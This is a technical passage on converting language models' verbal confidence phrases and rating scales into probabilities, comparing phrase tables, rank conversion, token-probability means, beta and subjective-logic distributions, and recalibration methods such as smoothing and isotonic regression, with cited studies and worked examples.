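The table's error varied widely between sets of questions. For GPT-4, ECE (with squared gaps) was 0.051 on trivia, 0.148 on science exam questions and 0.241 on TruthfulQA. GPT-4 chose much less confident phrases on TruthfulQA, yet the error was largest there. A fixed table cannot correct for this, because it assigns "likely" the same probability however often the model is right when it uses that word.

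The survey numbers are also less reliable than their decimals suggest. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined several studies of human readers into a table of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. The table gives "very likely" 0.853, "likely" 0.655, "possible" 0.464 and "unlikely" 0.198. One of the studies had used a scale from 1 to 7, which they rescaled linearly to 0–1, so part of the table also assumes that the points on a rating scale are equally spaced.

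Combining studies produced some odd values. "Absolutely certain" is 0.92, the same as "almost certain" and lower than "certain" at 0.962. This is probably because different groups of people rated the phrases on different scales, since "absolutely certain" has only 96 ratings and "certain" has 905.

"Possible" is especially hard to convert. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use and understand it to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also read the same phrase as a higher probability when the event is common than when it is rare. A single survey value ignores both kinds of variation. Keeping a distribution for each phrase would at least preserve the differences between people.

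Phrase tables can also be inconsistent. In the table by Duan and colleagues, "likely to rain" gives a 65.5% chance of rain, while "unlikely to stay dry" gives a 19.8% chance of staying dry, or an 80.2% chance of rain. The two phrases describe the same event with similar strength, but their probabilities differ by almost 15 points. Equal spacing avoids this because its levels are symmetrical. A 4 for rain becomes 0.75 and a 2 for dry weather becomes 0.25, so both give the same chance of rain.

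Developers also use these tables in reverse, to turn probabilities into phrases. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes the probabilities people assign to 35 common expressions from a review of earlier studies and uses them to choose a phrase that matches a model's confidence. Readers should then understand roughly the intended number, provided they resemble the people surveyed.

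### Whether models and people read the phrases alike

Using a phrase table assumes that the rater and the survey respondents mean similar things by the same words. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* with 94 people, ten models and 14 phrases. In a typical item, they stated that Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets, and asked how probable Maria thinks this is. Answers ran from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The statements were about unknown people and events so that readers would have no opinions of their own about them.

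The main measure was the chance that an answer exactly matched a randomly chosen person's. The table also shows how many percentage points each rater's average for a phrase was from the human average.

| Rater | Exact agreement with a random person | Distance from human average |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common human answer | 27.6% | not given |
| Gemini | 25.4% | 4.1 |
| GPT-4 | 24.4% | 4.6 |
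| GPT-4o | 18.9% | 5.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.8% | 12.0 |
| An individual person, on average | 17.6% | 8.9 |
| OLMo 7B | 11.1% | 21.4 |
| Gemma 2B | 8.1% | 20.2 |

Two people gave the same number for the same phrase only about one time in six. Seven of the ten models matched people significantly better than people matched one another, partly because always giving the most common answer scores well on this measure, and the models' answers varied much less than people's. A model can therefore represent the average reader well but still misinterpret what a particular user means by a phrase.

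The models did worse when Belem and colleagues repeated the test with 60 statements of general knowledge, some true and some false. The question was still about the speaker's belief, so the truth of the statement should not have affected the answers. But answers from the six models with the best agreement averaged 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones, a much larger difference than people showed. For "possible" the difference was 49.5 points. In another test with 400 school science statements, nine of the ten models showed the same bias, with differences of about 6 to 17 points.

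In a system that records what its users believe, a model's own estimate of a claim can distort the record. If a user says that a false claim is "probably" true, a model asked to convert the sentence into a number may give one that is too low because it also takes into account how likely the claim is. A lookup table avoids this problem because it converts only the word "probably".

Newer models still interpret probability phrases differently from people. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the probabilities that 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, assigned to 11 phrases with averages from 20 older studies of people. On average, the models ranked the phrases in the same order as people and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain", but gave most other phrases higher probabilities. The largest difference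 was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people. A person who reads "unlikely" in a model's answer will therefore tend to infer a lower probability than the model would assign to the word.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model converted between numbers and phrases consistently. They gave it a number from 0 to 100, asked for a matching phrase, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase stood for. The second number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Always answering 50 would give an average error of about 25, and four models did worse than that: GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen-14B, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. With models like these, a system that passes confidence along as words may lose most of the information.

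Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier but did not remove the upward shift, and it sometimes introduced new errors. GPT-5.4 nano, for instance, occasionally reversed the scale and gave "impossible" a high probability.

Models also have difficulty choosing a phrase for a known probability. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on simulated forecasts about subjects such as floods, cancer and restaurants. The models had to choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They usually chose the same phrase when given the same forecast again, but the phrases did not reliably get stronger as the probabilities rose. The problem remained even when the prompt stated the most likely value, so that the models did not have to work it out. The scores also penalised models that left some phrases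 unused, so a low score may partly reflect a narrow range of phrases.

*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched people's readings of some English phrases but not others, and that the differences changed with Chinese contexts and gendered roles. A conversion table based on English-speaking respondents is therefore a doubtful choice for a multilingual system.

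A phrase table can be miscalibrated for a model's own answers even if the meaning of each phrase is agreed. For example, "likely" might mean 70% in both the model's usage and its readers', while only half of the answers labelled "likely" are correct. Duan and colleagues asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to include phrases from the human table in their answers, then checked whether the converted values separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was above chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on maths word problems, where AUROC was 0.41, meaning that wrong answers tended to come with more confident phrases than right ones.

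Duan and colleagues also report values fitted to GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions, which are very different from the human ones. "Very likely" has a value of 0.355, and "likely" has 0. But the published values run from exactly 0 to exactly 1 and are all multiples of 1/31, which suggests that the researchers stretched a narrower range to fill the scale. If so, the values show how the phrases rank for GPT-4o but not how often its "likely" answers are correct.

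### Converting a rating to a rank

Sicilia and Alikhani (2025), in *Evaluating Theory of (an uncertain) Mind*, needed probabilities for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether language models can tell from a conversation how strongly a speaker holds a belief. Their datasets contained ratings of satisfaction or liking, which don't correspond to any event that somebody could check. They therefore changed the event from "this person is satisfied" to "this person is more satisfied than would occur by chance", and defined its probability as:

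p = P(m > M)

Here m is the person's rating and M is a rating drawn at random from the dataset. To convert a rating, you add up the shares of people who chose a lower level. Suppose that 5, 10, 15, 40 and 30% of people choose levels 1 to 5:

| Rating | Share of people | Equal spacing | Rank, p = P(m > M) | Rank, counting ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
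| 3 | 15% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 40% | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 30% | 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

A 4 becomes 0.30 because 5 + 10 + 15 = 30% of people gave a lower rating, and a 5 becomes 0.70. Each result is the exact probability that the rating is higher than one drawn at random from the dataset. The conversion also uses only the order of the levels, which avoids the main objection to equal spacing.

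The disadvantage is that a person's probability depends on everyone else's ratings. If the shares in the example were reversed, so that most people chose 1 or 2, the same answer of 4 would become 0.85 instead of 0.30. Anyone using the conversion must choose a sensible comparison group and assume that its members use the scale in roughly the same way.

Ties also have a large effect on short scales. The formula counts a tie as a failure to beat the random rating, and 40% of the people in the example chose 4, so a 4 converts to only 0.30. As a result, 70% of people receive a probability of 0.30 or less, even though 70% chose one of the top two levels. Counting ties as half, as AUROC does, would raise a 4 to 0.50. Neither rule is wrong, but a system that acts above a threshold of 0.4 would act on a 4 only if ties count as half.

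Sicilia and Alikhani describe the converted rating as the speaker's uncertainty. That description is doubtful because the rank measures how strong the speaker's feeling is compared with other people's, and the dataset doesn't record how sure the speaker was.

Sicilia and Alikhani warn that the method doesn't work for many future events, such as whether a negotiation will end in a deal. If a negotiator is more confident of a deal than 70% of negotiators are, a deal is not necessarily 70% likely, because the whole group could be too optimistic. Converting such ratings may require data on how often deals happened.

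### How well models predicted the ranks

Sicilia and Alikhani tested eight models on three collections of conversations. CaSiNo contains negotiations over camping supplies, CANDOR contains video calls between strangers, and MultiWOZ contains conversations with a booking service. In the first two, the speakers rated their own satisfaction or liking. In MultiWOZ, crowd-workers rated how satisfied the user seemed.

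Seven chat models read the conversations and gave a certainty from 1 to 10, which the researchers divided by 10. They compared the results with the speakers' converted ratings, using the share of variance explained. On this measure, 100% is perfect, 0% is no better than always predicting the average, and negative values are worse.

The raw predictions were very poor, at −370%, with an average error of 44.9 percentage points. Two kinds of rescaling, each normally fitted to 100 examples, gave different results:

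- **Linear rescaling** multiplies the prediction by one constant, adds another, and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. It raised the variance explained to 1.5% and cut the average error to 22.2 points.
- **Logistic rescaling** does the same to the log odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), and then converts back to a probability. It reached only −180%, with an average error of 31.9 points.

Sicilia and Alikhani conclude that the relationship is unlikely to be linear in the log odds. The rank conversion may also have contributed to the failure, because it gives everyone who chooses the lowest level a probability of 0. That probability has log odds of minus infinity, so the software must substitute a large negative number, and a few such values can distort the whole fit.

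The eighth model turned each conversation into a list of numbers instead of giving ratings, and the researchers trained separate predictors on those numbers. With eight times as much training data, the best predictor explained 1.3% of the variance, compared with 2.1% for linear rescaling on the same amount of data. Linear rescaling scored 12.5% on one split of that larger dataset but −5.3% on another, so the best split is weak evidence of typical performance.

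For the four smaller chat models, averaging ten answers per conversation helped somewhat. With that averaging and linear rescaling, the results were:

| Conversations | Average of seven models | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANDOR (strangers) | 0.5% | 2.3% (Mixtral 8x7B) | 2.7% |
| CaSiNo (negotiations) | 2.0% | 3.9% (Mixtral 8x22B) | not measured |
| MultiWOZ (bookings) | 4.2% | 6.8% (GPT-4o) | not measured |

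The best result was about 7%, for booking conversations, where users have good reason to make their wishes clear. The human figure comes from CANDOR ratings of how much people thought their conversation partner liked them, again linearly rescaled. People did only slightly better than the best model, even though they had taken part in the whole conversation and the models were given less than half of an average conversation.

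Telling the models a speaker's age, sex, race and education improved the larger models a little. GPT-4o, for example, improved from 2.2% to 3.3% across CANDOR and CaSiNo. The same information made the smaller models slightly worse on average.

A harder task was to predict how far a person's guess about their partner differed from the partner's real feelings. The target is the difference between the two ratings after rank conversion. With the shares in the example above, guessing 5 when the partner chose 4 is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 too high, while guessing 3 when the partner chose 2 is only 0.10 too high, although both guesses are one level too high. No method explained more than 0.3% of the variance on average.

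These low figures are weak evidence against the rank conversion. Sicilia and Alikhani did not run the same test with equally spaced ratings, so it is unclear whether the conversion caused the low figures or the conversations reveal little about what the speakers felt. The human result makes the second explanation more plausible, at least for CANDOR. The chat models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

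Rough ratings were still useful for a simpler decision, predicting whether both speakers in the negotiations were satisfied. In a separate test, two Llama 3 models answered either with a direct yes or no or with a certainty from 1 to 10, where anything above 5 counted as yes. Using the ratings raised accuracy from 60.5% to 65.5% for the smaller model and from 68.5% to 70.5% for the larger one. The researchers used the scale's verbal labels to determine satisfaction, so this test did not involve the rank conversion.

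## Keeping a distribution instead of one number

A fixed conversion stores one number, which can leave out how much evidence supports the estimate, and the system will need that to update the estimate later. Suppose two people each put the chance that a supplier delivers on time at 70%, one after watching a hundred deliveries and the other after hearing about two. If the next three deliveries are late, the second person should lower their estimate much more. A system that stored only 0.7 for each person can't determine which estimate to lower more.

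The alternative is to store a distribution, which is a set of possible values with a weight on each. Developers use at least three kinds, which are easy to confuse:

- **Over the levels of a scale.** A model writes 4 with probability 0.6 and 5 with probability 0.4.
- **Over what a phrase means.** Some readers take "likely" to mean 60% and others take it to mean 80%.
- **Over an unknown probability.** The supplier's true on-time rate is probably between 0.6 and 0.8, but it could be lower.

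Only the last of these distributions is about the supplier. The distribution over levels describes how a model fills in a scale, and the one over meanings describes how people interpret those levels.

### The mean of the levels

Before a model writes a rating, it assigns a probability to every level. A program that can read these token probabilities can take their mean, often called the expected score:

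s = Σ k × p(k)

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports an example in which a model scored a travel blog post about Hawaii from 1 to 5. The model gave level 3 a probability of 0.622 and level 4 a probability of 0.378, with almost nothing on the other levels. The most likely level is 3, but the mean is 3 × 0.622 + 4 × 0.378, or about 3.38, which also reflects the probability the model gave to level 4.

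The mean still hides the shape of the distribution. It is 3 when all the probability is on 3, and also when half is on 1 and half is on 5. Storing the standard deviation as well would separate these cases, since it is 0 in the first and 2 in the second. Averaging ratings also means treating the levels as equally spaced.

A more serious mistake is to read p(5) as the probability that a claim is true. Suppose a model rating its confidence in an answer writes 5 with probability 0.6 and 4 with probability 0.4. If it rated the same answer a thousand times, it would write 5 about 600 times, but whether the answer is correct would not change. The mean rating is 4.6, which equal spacing converts to 0.9, but that isn't the probability that the answer is correct either. Finding that probability requires cases with known outcomes.

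### What the mean gains over the most likely level

Most tests of the mean come from studies in which models grade other models' answers. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had four models grade pairs of answers from two collections in which people had chosen the better answer. A grader earned one point for preferring the same answer as people and half a point for a tie. Across several ways of scoring and ranking, the mean beat the most likely level in 92 of 120 comparisons.

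The table gives accuracy in percent when the graders scored each answer separately from 1 to 9. The method in the last column compares two answers without assuming that the scores are equally spaced. It takes the probability that a score drawn for one answer is higher than a score drawn for the other, and subtracts the probability that it is lower.

| Grader and test | Most likely level | Mean | Order only |
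|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 84.0 | 88.0 | 87.8 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 80.5 | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 72.2 | 79.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 71.9 | 81.5 | 81.4 |

The order-only method does about as well as the mean, so the gain doesn't depend on treating the ratings as equally spaced. Anyone who only needs to know which of two answers is better can keep the whole distribution and avoid that assumption.

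Nearly all of the mean's gain over the most likely level comes from breaking ties. On RewardBench, Llama-3.1-8B gave both answers the same most likely level in 35% of pairs, and the mean picked the better answer in 69% of those. Since a tie counts as half correct, breaking these ties adds about 6.7 points of the total 7.1-point gain. For GPT-4o, the same calculation gives 3.7 of 4.0 points. When the most likely levels differed, the two methods were about equally accurate. The mean is therefore good at detecting slight preferences, but these results provide little evidence about whether 3.38 is a better estimate of an answer's quality than 3.

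Wang, Song and colleagues measured how often a grader's separate scores for two answers conflicted with its verdict when it compared them directly. Their method has the grader score each answer out of 100, takes the mean weighted by token probabilities, and rescales it to the original range. With Llama-3.1-70B as the grader, this reduced conflicts from 23.3% of pairs to 14.9%. G-Eval, an older method that also uses token probabilities, already reached 15.8%.

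Some of this reduction follows from the definition of a conflict. Two equal scores count as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, and means are rarely equal. Even random tie-breaking would remove about half of those conflicts. A better test is whether the scores moved closer to the human-checked reference scores, and the evidence that they did is weak. On the five-point scale, the new method's score was closer than the ordinary one in 45% to 57% of cases, depending on the grader.

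The formula printed in *TrustJudge* applies the exponential function to the probabilities themselves, which flattens the distribution. The Hawaii example would come out at 3.07 instead of 3.38. The accompanying text describes turning the probabilities into logits first, which would avoid the problem if the logits are the logarithms of the probabilities. It is simpler to divide each level's probability by the total for all the levels.

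### When to collapse the distribution

A system that combines several judgments should usually combine the distributions before picking a level. Wang, Zhang and Choi had Llama-3.1-8B compare pairs of answers, with ties allowed, in both orders because graders often favour an answer for its position. Picking the most likely verdict for each order and then combining the two gave 56.7% accuracy on RewardBench. Averaging the probabilities before picking a verdict raised accuracy to 73.1%. If the model leans strongly towards an answer in one order and weakly away from it in the other, the average keeps the difference in strength, which is lost when two opposite verdicts cancel out.

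Reasoning before the rating makes the distribution narrower. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's ratings on RewardBench was 0.103 without written reasoning and 0.039 with it. The explanation mostly determines the rating that follows, so the token probabilities reflect the model's uncertainty given that explanation, but not the chance that it would have reasoned differently on another attempt.

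The narrowing can reduce accuracy. On the same test, removing the reasoning raised the accuracy of the mean from 72.7% to 79.3% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 87.4% to 88.0% for GPT-4o. These graders date from 2024 and gave brief explanations, so the results may not carry over to current models that reason at length. But a developer who stores the width of a distribution should at least record whether the model reasoned first, because the same model can look much more certain under one prompt than another. Sampling several explanations and averaging the resulting distributions would recover some of the lost uncertainty, though Wang, Zhang and Choi did not test this.

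### From free text to a distribution over levels

Sometimes a self-report is a sentence rather than a rating. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who would "probably buy" a product and likes that it is easy to use. One reader might score this 4 out of 5 for intent to buy and another might score it 5, so a single level would hide the ambiguity.

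Their method, semantic similarity rating, has these steps:

1. Write an anchor sentence for each level, such as "It's very likely that I'd buy it" for the top one.
2. Use an embedding model to turn the response and each anchor into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between the response and each anchor, which is higher when their lists point in more similar directions.
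4. Subtract the lowest of the five similarities from all of them, and divide by the total so that the results add up to 1.

With invented similarities, the calculation looks like this:

| Level | Similarity | Minus the lowest | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.167 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.417 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.375 |

Without the subtraction, the five probabilities would all be between 0.18 and 0.22, because embedding models produce similar embeddings for "very likely to buy" and "very unlikely to buy", which are about the same subject. The subtraction also always gives one level a probability of zero, even if the text doesn't rule that level out. The full formula has an optional small constant to prevent this.

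Maier and colleagues had GPT-4o play consumers in 57 surveys about personal care products, which 9,300 people had answered. They averaged each response's distribution over six sets of anchors. To compare the model's answers with people's, they used a score that is 1 when two distributions are identical and falls as the largest gap between their running totals grows. The score averaged 0.88 with semantic similarity rating. It averaged only 0.26 when GPT-4o chose a number directly, because it nearly always chose 3 while most people chose 4 or 5. When GPT-4o converted its own written answers to numbers, the average was 0.72.

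This is good evidence that the method can imitate a whole population of survey answers, though the researchers tuned the anchors by hand on the same 57 surveys. It's much weaker evidence about any single response, because a system can get the overall distribution right while its individual answers carry much less information. In one experiment with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the researchers removed all the personal details from the prompts. The match with the human distributions improved to 0.91, but the model became much worse at telling popular products from unpopular ones. Its score on that task fell from 92% to 50%, where 100% is how well a repeat of the human survey would do.

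### Why a clear match is not confidence in a claim

Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, adds a confidence score to the method, based on entropy:

c = 1 − H ÷ log₂ K, where H = −Σ p(k) log₂ p(k)

Entropy, H, is zero when all the probability is on one level and reaches its maximum, log₂ K, when all K levels are equally likely. The score c is therefore 1 for a perfectly clear match and 0 for no preference. Vera Pichardo calls it a calibrated measure of how certain the mapping is, citing 69 test responses in which higher scores went with more correct ratings. That pattern would show that the score discriminates between correct and incorrect ratings, not that it is calibrated.

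Other results in the same paper count against calibration. The average confidence score was higher on 345 responses written by Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.57) than on the 69 human-written responses (0.50), but the method chose the expected level less often for the generated responses (50%) than for the human-written ones (65%). "Correct" here means agreement with one researcher's rating for the human-written responses and with the level the model was supposed to express for the generated ones, so accuracy doesn't measure whether a statement is true.

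The score also depends heavily on the temperature, τ. Vera Pichardo rescales the similarities so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then makes each level's probability proportional to exp(rescaled similarity ÷ τ). A smaller τ concentrates the probability on the best match. For the invented similarities above, τ = 0.2 gives a confidence of 0.48 and τ = 0.05 gives 0.77, with a final rating of 4 in both cases. On the 69 test responses, both settings produced 45 correct ratings, so their accuracy can't match both sets of confidence scores.

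Stretching can also produce high confidence for irrelevant text. Suppose a response has a similarity of 0.20 to four anchors and 0.21 to the fifth, so it barely resembles any of them. After stretching, those values become 0 and 1, and the confidence at τ = 0.2 is 0.90.

Even without these faults, the score would be unsuitable for a belief state, because it measures how clearly a response matches one rating, not how sure the speaker is. One of the paper's test responses begins "Maybe. It depends on whether they have what I need". Its stretched similarity is 1 for the middle level and at most 0.31 for any other, which at τ = 0.2 puts the confidence above 0.7. High confidence is appropriate for rating this response a 3, but the person who wrote it is openly unsure. A system that stored the score as the speaker's confidence would record clear doubt as a strong belief.

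The score may still help choose which responses a person should check. Asking a model to rate the text was more accurate than this method, with Claude Haiku 4.5 matching 87% of the reference ratings. Vera Pichardo recommends semantic similarity as an independent check on a model's ratings, which seems a better use for it. A different embedding model raised the method's accuracy to 77%. Rewriting the anchors in everyday language had a larger effect in a pilot with 17 responses, so the choice of anchors deserves as much attention as the formula.

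### A phrase as a range of probabilities

Phrase tables give "maybe" one probability, although people disagree about what the word means. Wang, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, instead represent each phrase by a beta distribution, a curve over probabilities from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, set its shape. The mean is α ÷ (α + β), and for a given mean the curve gets narrower as α + β grows. Their suggested distribution for "maybe" is Beta(2, 2), which peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends.

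The width is meant to cover both the range of probabilities one person may mean by a phrase, such as 80% to 100% for "high confidence", and the differences in that range between people. The researchers fitted their curves to a survey of 142 radiologists and to the social media survey behind Tian and colleagues' phrase table. If each respondent gives one number per phrase, the fitted width shows how much people disagree, but not the range any one of them had in mind. A system that uses this width to store one user's beliefs may therefore store too much or too little uncertainty.

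To measure calibration, Wang, Lam and colleagues divide each use of a phrase among all the probability groups in the ECE calculation. With five groups of equal width, a finding described as "maybe" counts as 0.104 of a case in the lowest group, 0.248, 0.296 and 0.248 in the next three, and 0.104 in the highest. They applied this method to 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports, treating the more detailed CT report as the truth. Radiologists generally underestimated the chance of disease when they used phrases such as "possibly" and overestimated it when they used "likely".

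This version of ECE penalises a distribution's width even when its average is exactly right. If a radiologist only ever says "maybe", and the disease is present in exactly half of those patients, then treating "maybe" as the single value 0.5 gives an ECE of 0. Treating it as Beta(2, 2) gives about 0.19, because part of each case counts as a prediction such as 10% or 90%, and the disease is present half the time in those groups too. Comparing the distributions' averages with the outcomes avoids this, and the researchers do so when they compare their recalibration method with older ones.

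The same property complicates their comparison of ways to get curves for a language model. On science questions, GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.20 with phrases and curves from the social media survey, 0.16 when it gave its own α and β for each answer, and 0.11 when it chose from twelve phrases with curves that GPT-4o had written in advance. The order was the same on TruthfulQA, with ECEs of 0.37, 0.30 and 0.26. Fixed, model-written phrases may well be the best choice, but narrower curves could explain part of their advantage.

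### Belief about an unknown probability

The two people with different experience of the supplier need a distribution over the on-time rate itself. Subjective logic, a form of probabilistic logic associated with the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, provides a compact one. Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou (2025), in *Subjective Logic Encodings*, use it to store the labels that people give to training data. An opinion has three parts:

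- **b**, the belief in each possible outcome
- **u**, the uncertainty, a single number that makes the beliefs and u add up to 1
- **a**, the base rate of each outcome, meaning its probability before any evidence

The mean probability of each outcome is b + ua, so uncertainty hands its share to the base rates. The opinion also corresponds to a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution to any number of outcomes. With K outcomes, its parameters are:

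α = 2b ÷ u + Ka

For a statement that is true or false, K is 2, and base rates of 0.5 make the last term 1 for each outcome. Two quite different opinions can then have the same mean:

| | Opinion A | Opinion B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief (true, false) | (0.6, 0.2) | (0.45, 0.05) |
| Uncertainty | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Mean probability of true | 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 | 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 |
| Dirichlet parameters | (7, 3) | (2.8, 1.2) |
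| Standard deviation | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Mean after three contrary cases | 7 ÷ 13 = 0.54 | 2.8 ÷ 7 = 0.40 |

Each contrary case adds 1 to the second parameter. After three late deliveries, opinion A still favours the supplier and opinion B does not.

If the system must make a single decision now and only the outcome matters, it should act the same way in A and B, because the probability of success is 0.7 in both. The width of the distribution matters when the system will get more evidence or can choose to gather some before acting, and when it combines opinions. The width's meaning is less clear for a one-off claim, such as whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, because there is no underlying rate that repeated cases could reveal. For such a claim, the width can only describe how much new evidence should change the stored belief.

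With more than two outcomes, the mean formula and the Dirichlet parameters can give different means. Suppose there are five outcomes with base rates of 0.2, a belief of 0.5 in the first outcome and an uncertainty of 0.5. The mean formula gives the first outcome 0.6, but the Dirichlet parameters are (3, 1, 1, 1, 1), which give it a mean of 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. Replacing Ka with 2a in the Dirichlet parameters gives the same mean as the mean formula for any K.

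### Where the uncertainty comes from

The weak point is the uncertainty value u, because Vasilakes and colleagues allow "any mapping" from a person's reported uncertainty to the range from 0 to 1. The belief is then (1 − u) times the person's label or stated probabilities. Opinion A could come from someone who says 75% and is assigned u = 0.2, and opinion B from someone who says 90% and is assigned u = 0.5.

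The choice of mapping has large effects because u stands for an amount of evidence. In the Dirichlet formula, the terms 2b ÷ u work like counts of observed cases, which add up to 8 for opinion A and 2 for opinion B. Suppose a person labels a claim "true" and rates their confidence 4 out of 5. The rules allow one developer to convert the 4 to u = 0.25, which stores the equivalent of 6 observations, and another to convert it to u = 0.1, which stores the equivalent of 18. If a 5 becomes u = 0, the evidence is infinite and no later observation can change the belief, just as with a stored probability of 1.

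Combining opinions makes the problem worse. The usual rule, cumulative fusion, adds up the evidence behind each opinion. This is reasonable for people who have seen different things, but not for repeated answers from the same model. Ten answers that each have u = 0.5 would combine to an uncertainty of about 0.09, even though the model received no new evidence between answers.

Subjective logic can reduce trust in a rater by multiplying the beliefs by the rater's reliability and adding the remainder to the uncertainty. With a reliability of 0.5, opinion A becomes (0.3, 0.1) with u = 0.6, and its mean falls from 0.7 to 0.6. But the system then needs a good estimate of the rater's reliability.

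Vasilakes and colleagues tested their encodings on artificial data, with ten simulated annotators who differed in confidence and reliability. They knew of no real dataset with all the kinds of uncertainty they wanted to model. The combined opinions recovered the true distribution of labels better than a majority vote or a simple average. However, the simulation used each annotator's confidence to decide how much to blur the labels, so the confidence was informative by design. The result supports the rules for combining opinions when u is right, but it doesn't show how to get u from a person's rating.

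Counting cases is a less arbitrary way to set u. If a developer has checked eight similar claims and found six of them true, u = 2 ÷ (2 + 8) = 0.2 and the beliefs are 0.6 and 0.2, which is opinion A. The uncertainty is then based on recorded outcomes that someone else can check.

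## Conversions learned from recorded outcomes

A developer who has recorded ratings and whether the corresponding answers were right can use that record to estimate the probability for each rating level instead of guessing. Fitting a conversion this way is called recalibration. The main choice is how flexible to make the conversion. A very flexible one can fit any pattern in the data, including chance patterns in a small sample. A rigid one varies less from sample to sample, but it may stay inaccurate however much data the developer collects.

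### Counting how often each level is right

The simplest method converts each rating to the observed accuracy of answers with that rating. In the invented example of 200 answers, 39 of the 60 answers rated 4 were correct, so a rating of 4 becomes a probability of 0.65.

Tian and colleagues learned conversions for verbal phrases from recorded outcomes. They set each phrase's probability to its accuracy on four fifths of their questions, then tested these values on the rest. The fitted values had a lower calibration error than the survey values in 13 of 15 comparisons. For GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, the error, calculated with squared gaps, fell from 0.241 to 0.082. A phrase that never appeared in answers to the fitting questions kept its survey value. A phrase that appeared only once got a value of 1 if that answer was right and 0 if it was wrong.

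Smoothing prevents this. The usual rule adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every level:

p = (correct + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

For the 200 answers, this gives 0.33, 0.41, 0.56, 0.65 and 0.84 for levels 1 to 5. Level 1, with 10 answers, rises from 0.30 to 0.33, while level 5, with 90, barely changes. A level whose only answer is right gets 0.67 instead of 1.

The rule also gives a distribution for each level, Beta(correct + 1, wrong + 1), whose mean is p. Its standard deviation is 0.13 for level 1 and 0.04 for level 5, so storing the distribution also records how little evidence there is about level 1. One weakness is that an unused level gets 0.5, even though 69% of all answers were right. Adding 2 × 0.69 instead of 1 to the number of correct answers pulls rarely used levels towards the overall accuracy.

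### Keeping the levels in order

Observed accuracies can come out in the wrong order by chance. Suppose that 9 of the 15 answers rated 2 had been correct instead of 6. Level 2 would then have an accuracy of 0.60 and level 3 only 0.56. Isotonic regression repairs this by finding the values that fit the outcomes best, in squared error, without ever decreasing from one level to the next:

1. List the accuracies: 0.30, 0.60, 0.56, 0.65, 0.844.
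2. Find two neighbours in the wrong order, here levels 2 and 3.
3. Merge them and use their joint accuracy, (9 + 14) ÷ (15 + 25) = 23 ÷ 40 = 0.575.
4. Repeat until every value is at least as high as the one before it.

The resulting probabilities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.30, 0.575, 0.575, 0.65 and 0.844, so ratings of 2 and 3 are no longer distinguished. That seems reasonable here, because samples this small would reverse the order of the two levels about 15% of the time even if their true accuracies were 0.40 and 0.56.

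In the original 200 answers, accuracy never falls as the rating rises, so isotonic regression returns the observed accuracies unchanged. On a short scale, it is the counting method plus a step that merges levels whose accuracies are out of order, and it is also unreliable when counts are small. The code in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) requires at least ten items per group when it counts accuracy within groups, but its isotonic regression has no such minimum. Smoothing after the merge helps, and would give 24 ÷ 42, or 0.571, for the merged levels.

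The order constraint may also protect discrimination. Tian and colleagues fitted each phrase separately. Calibration improved, but the ranking of answers got slightly worse in 13 of 15 comparisons, probably because noise put some phrases in the wrong order. They measured ranking by a system's accuracy on the answers it keeps as it discards the least confident ones.

Isotonic regression usually lowers expected calibration error (ECE) a lot. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), it reduced the ECE of stated confidence in 19 of 21 combinations of three models and seven datasets, in one case from 0.380 to 0.014. In the other two combinations, the ECE was already below 0.015.

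### Fitting a curve

Platt scaling replaces the separate values with a curve that has two fitted numbers, a and b:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a × x + b

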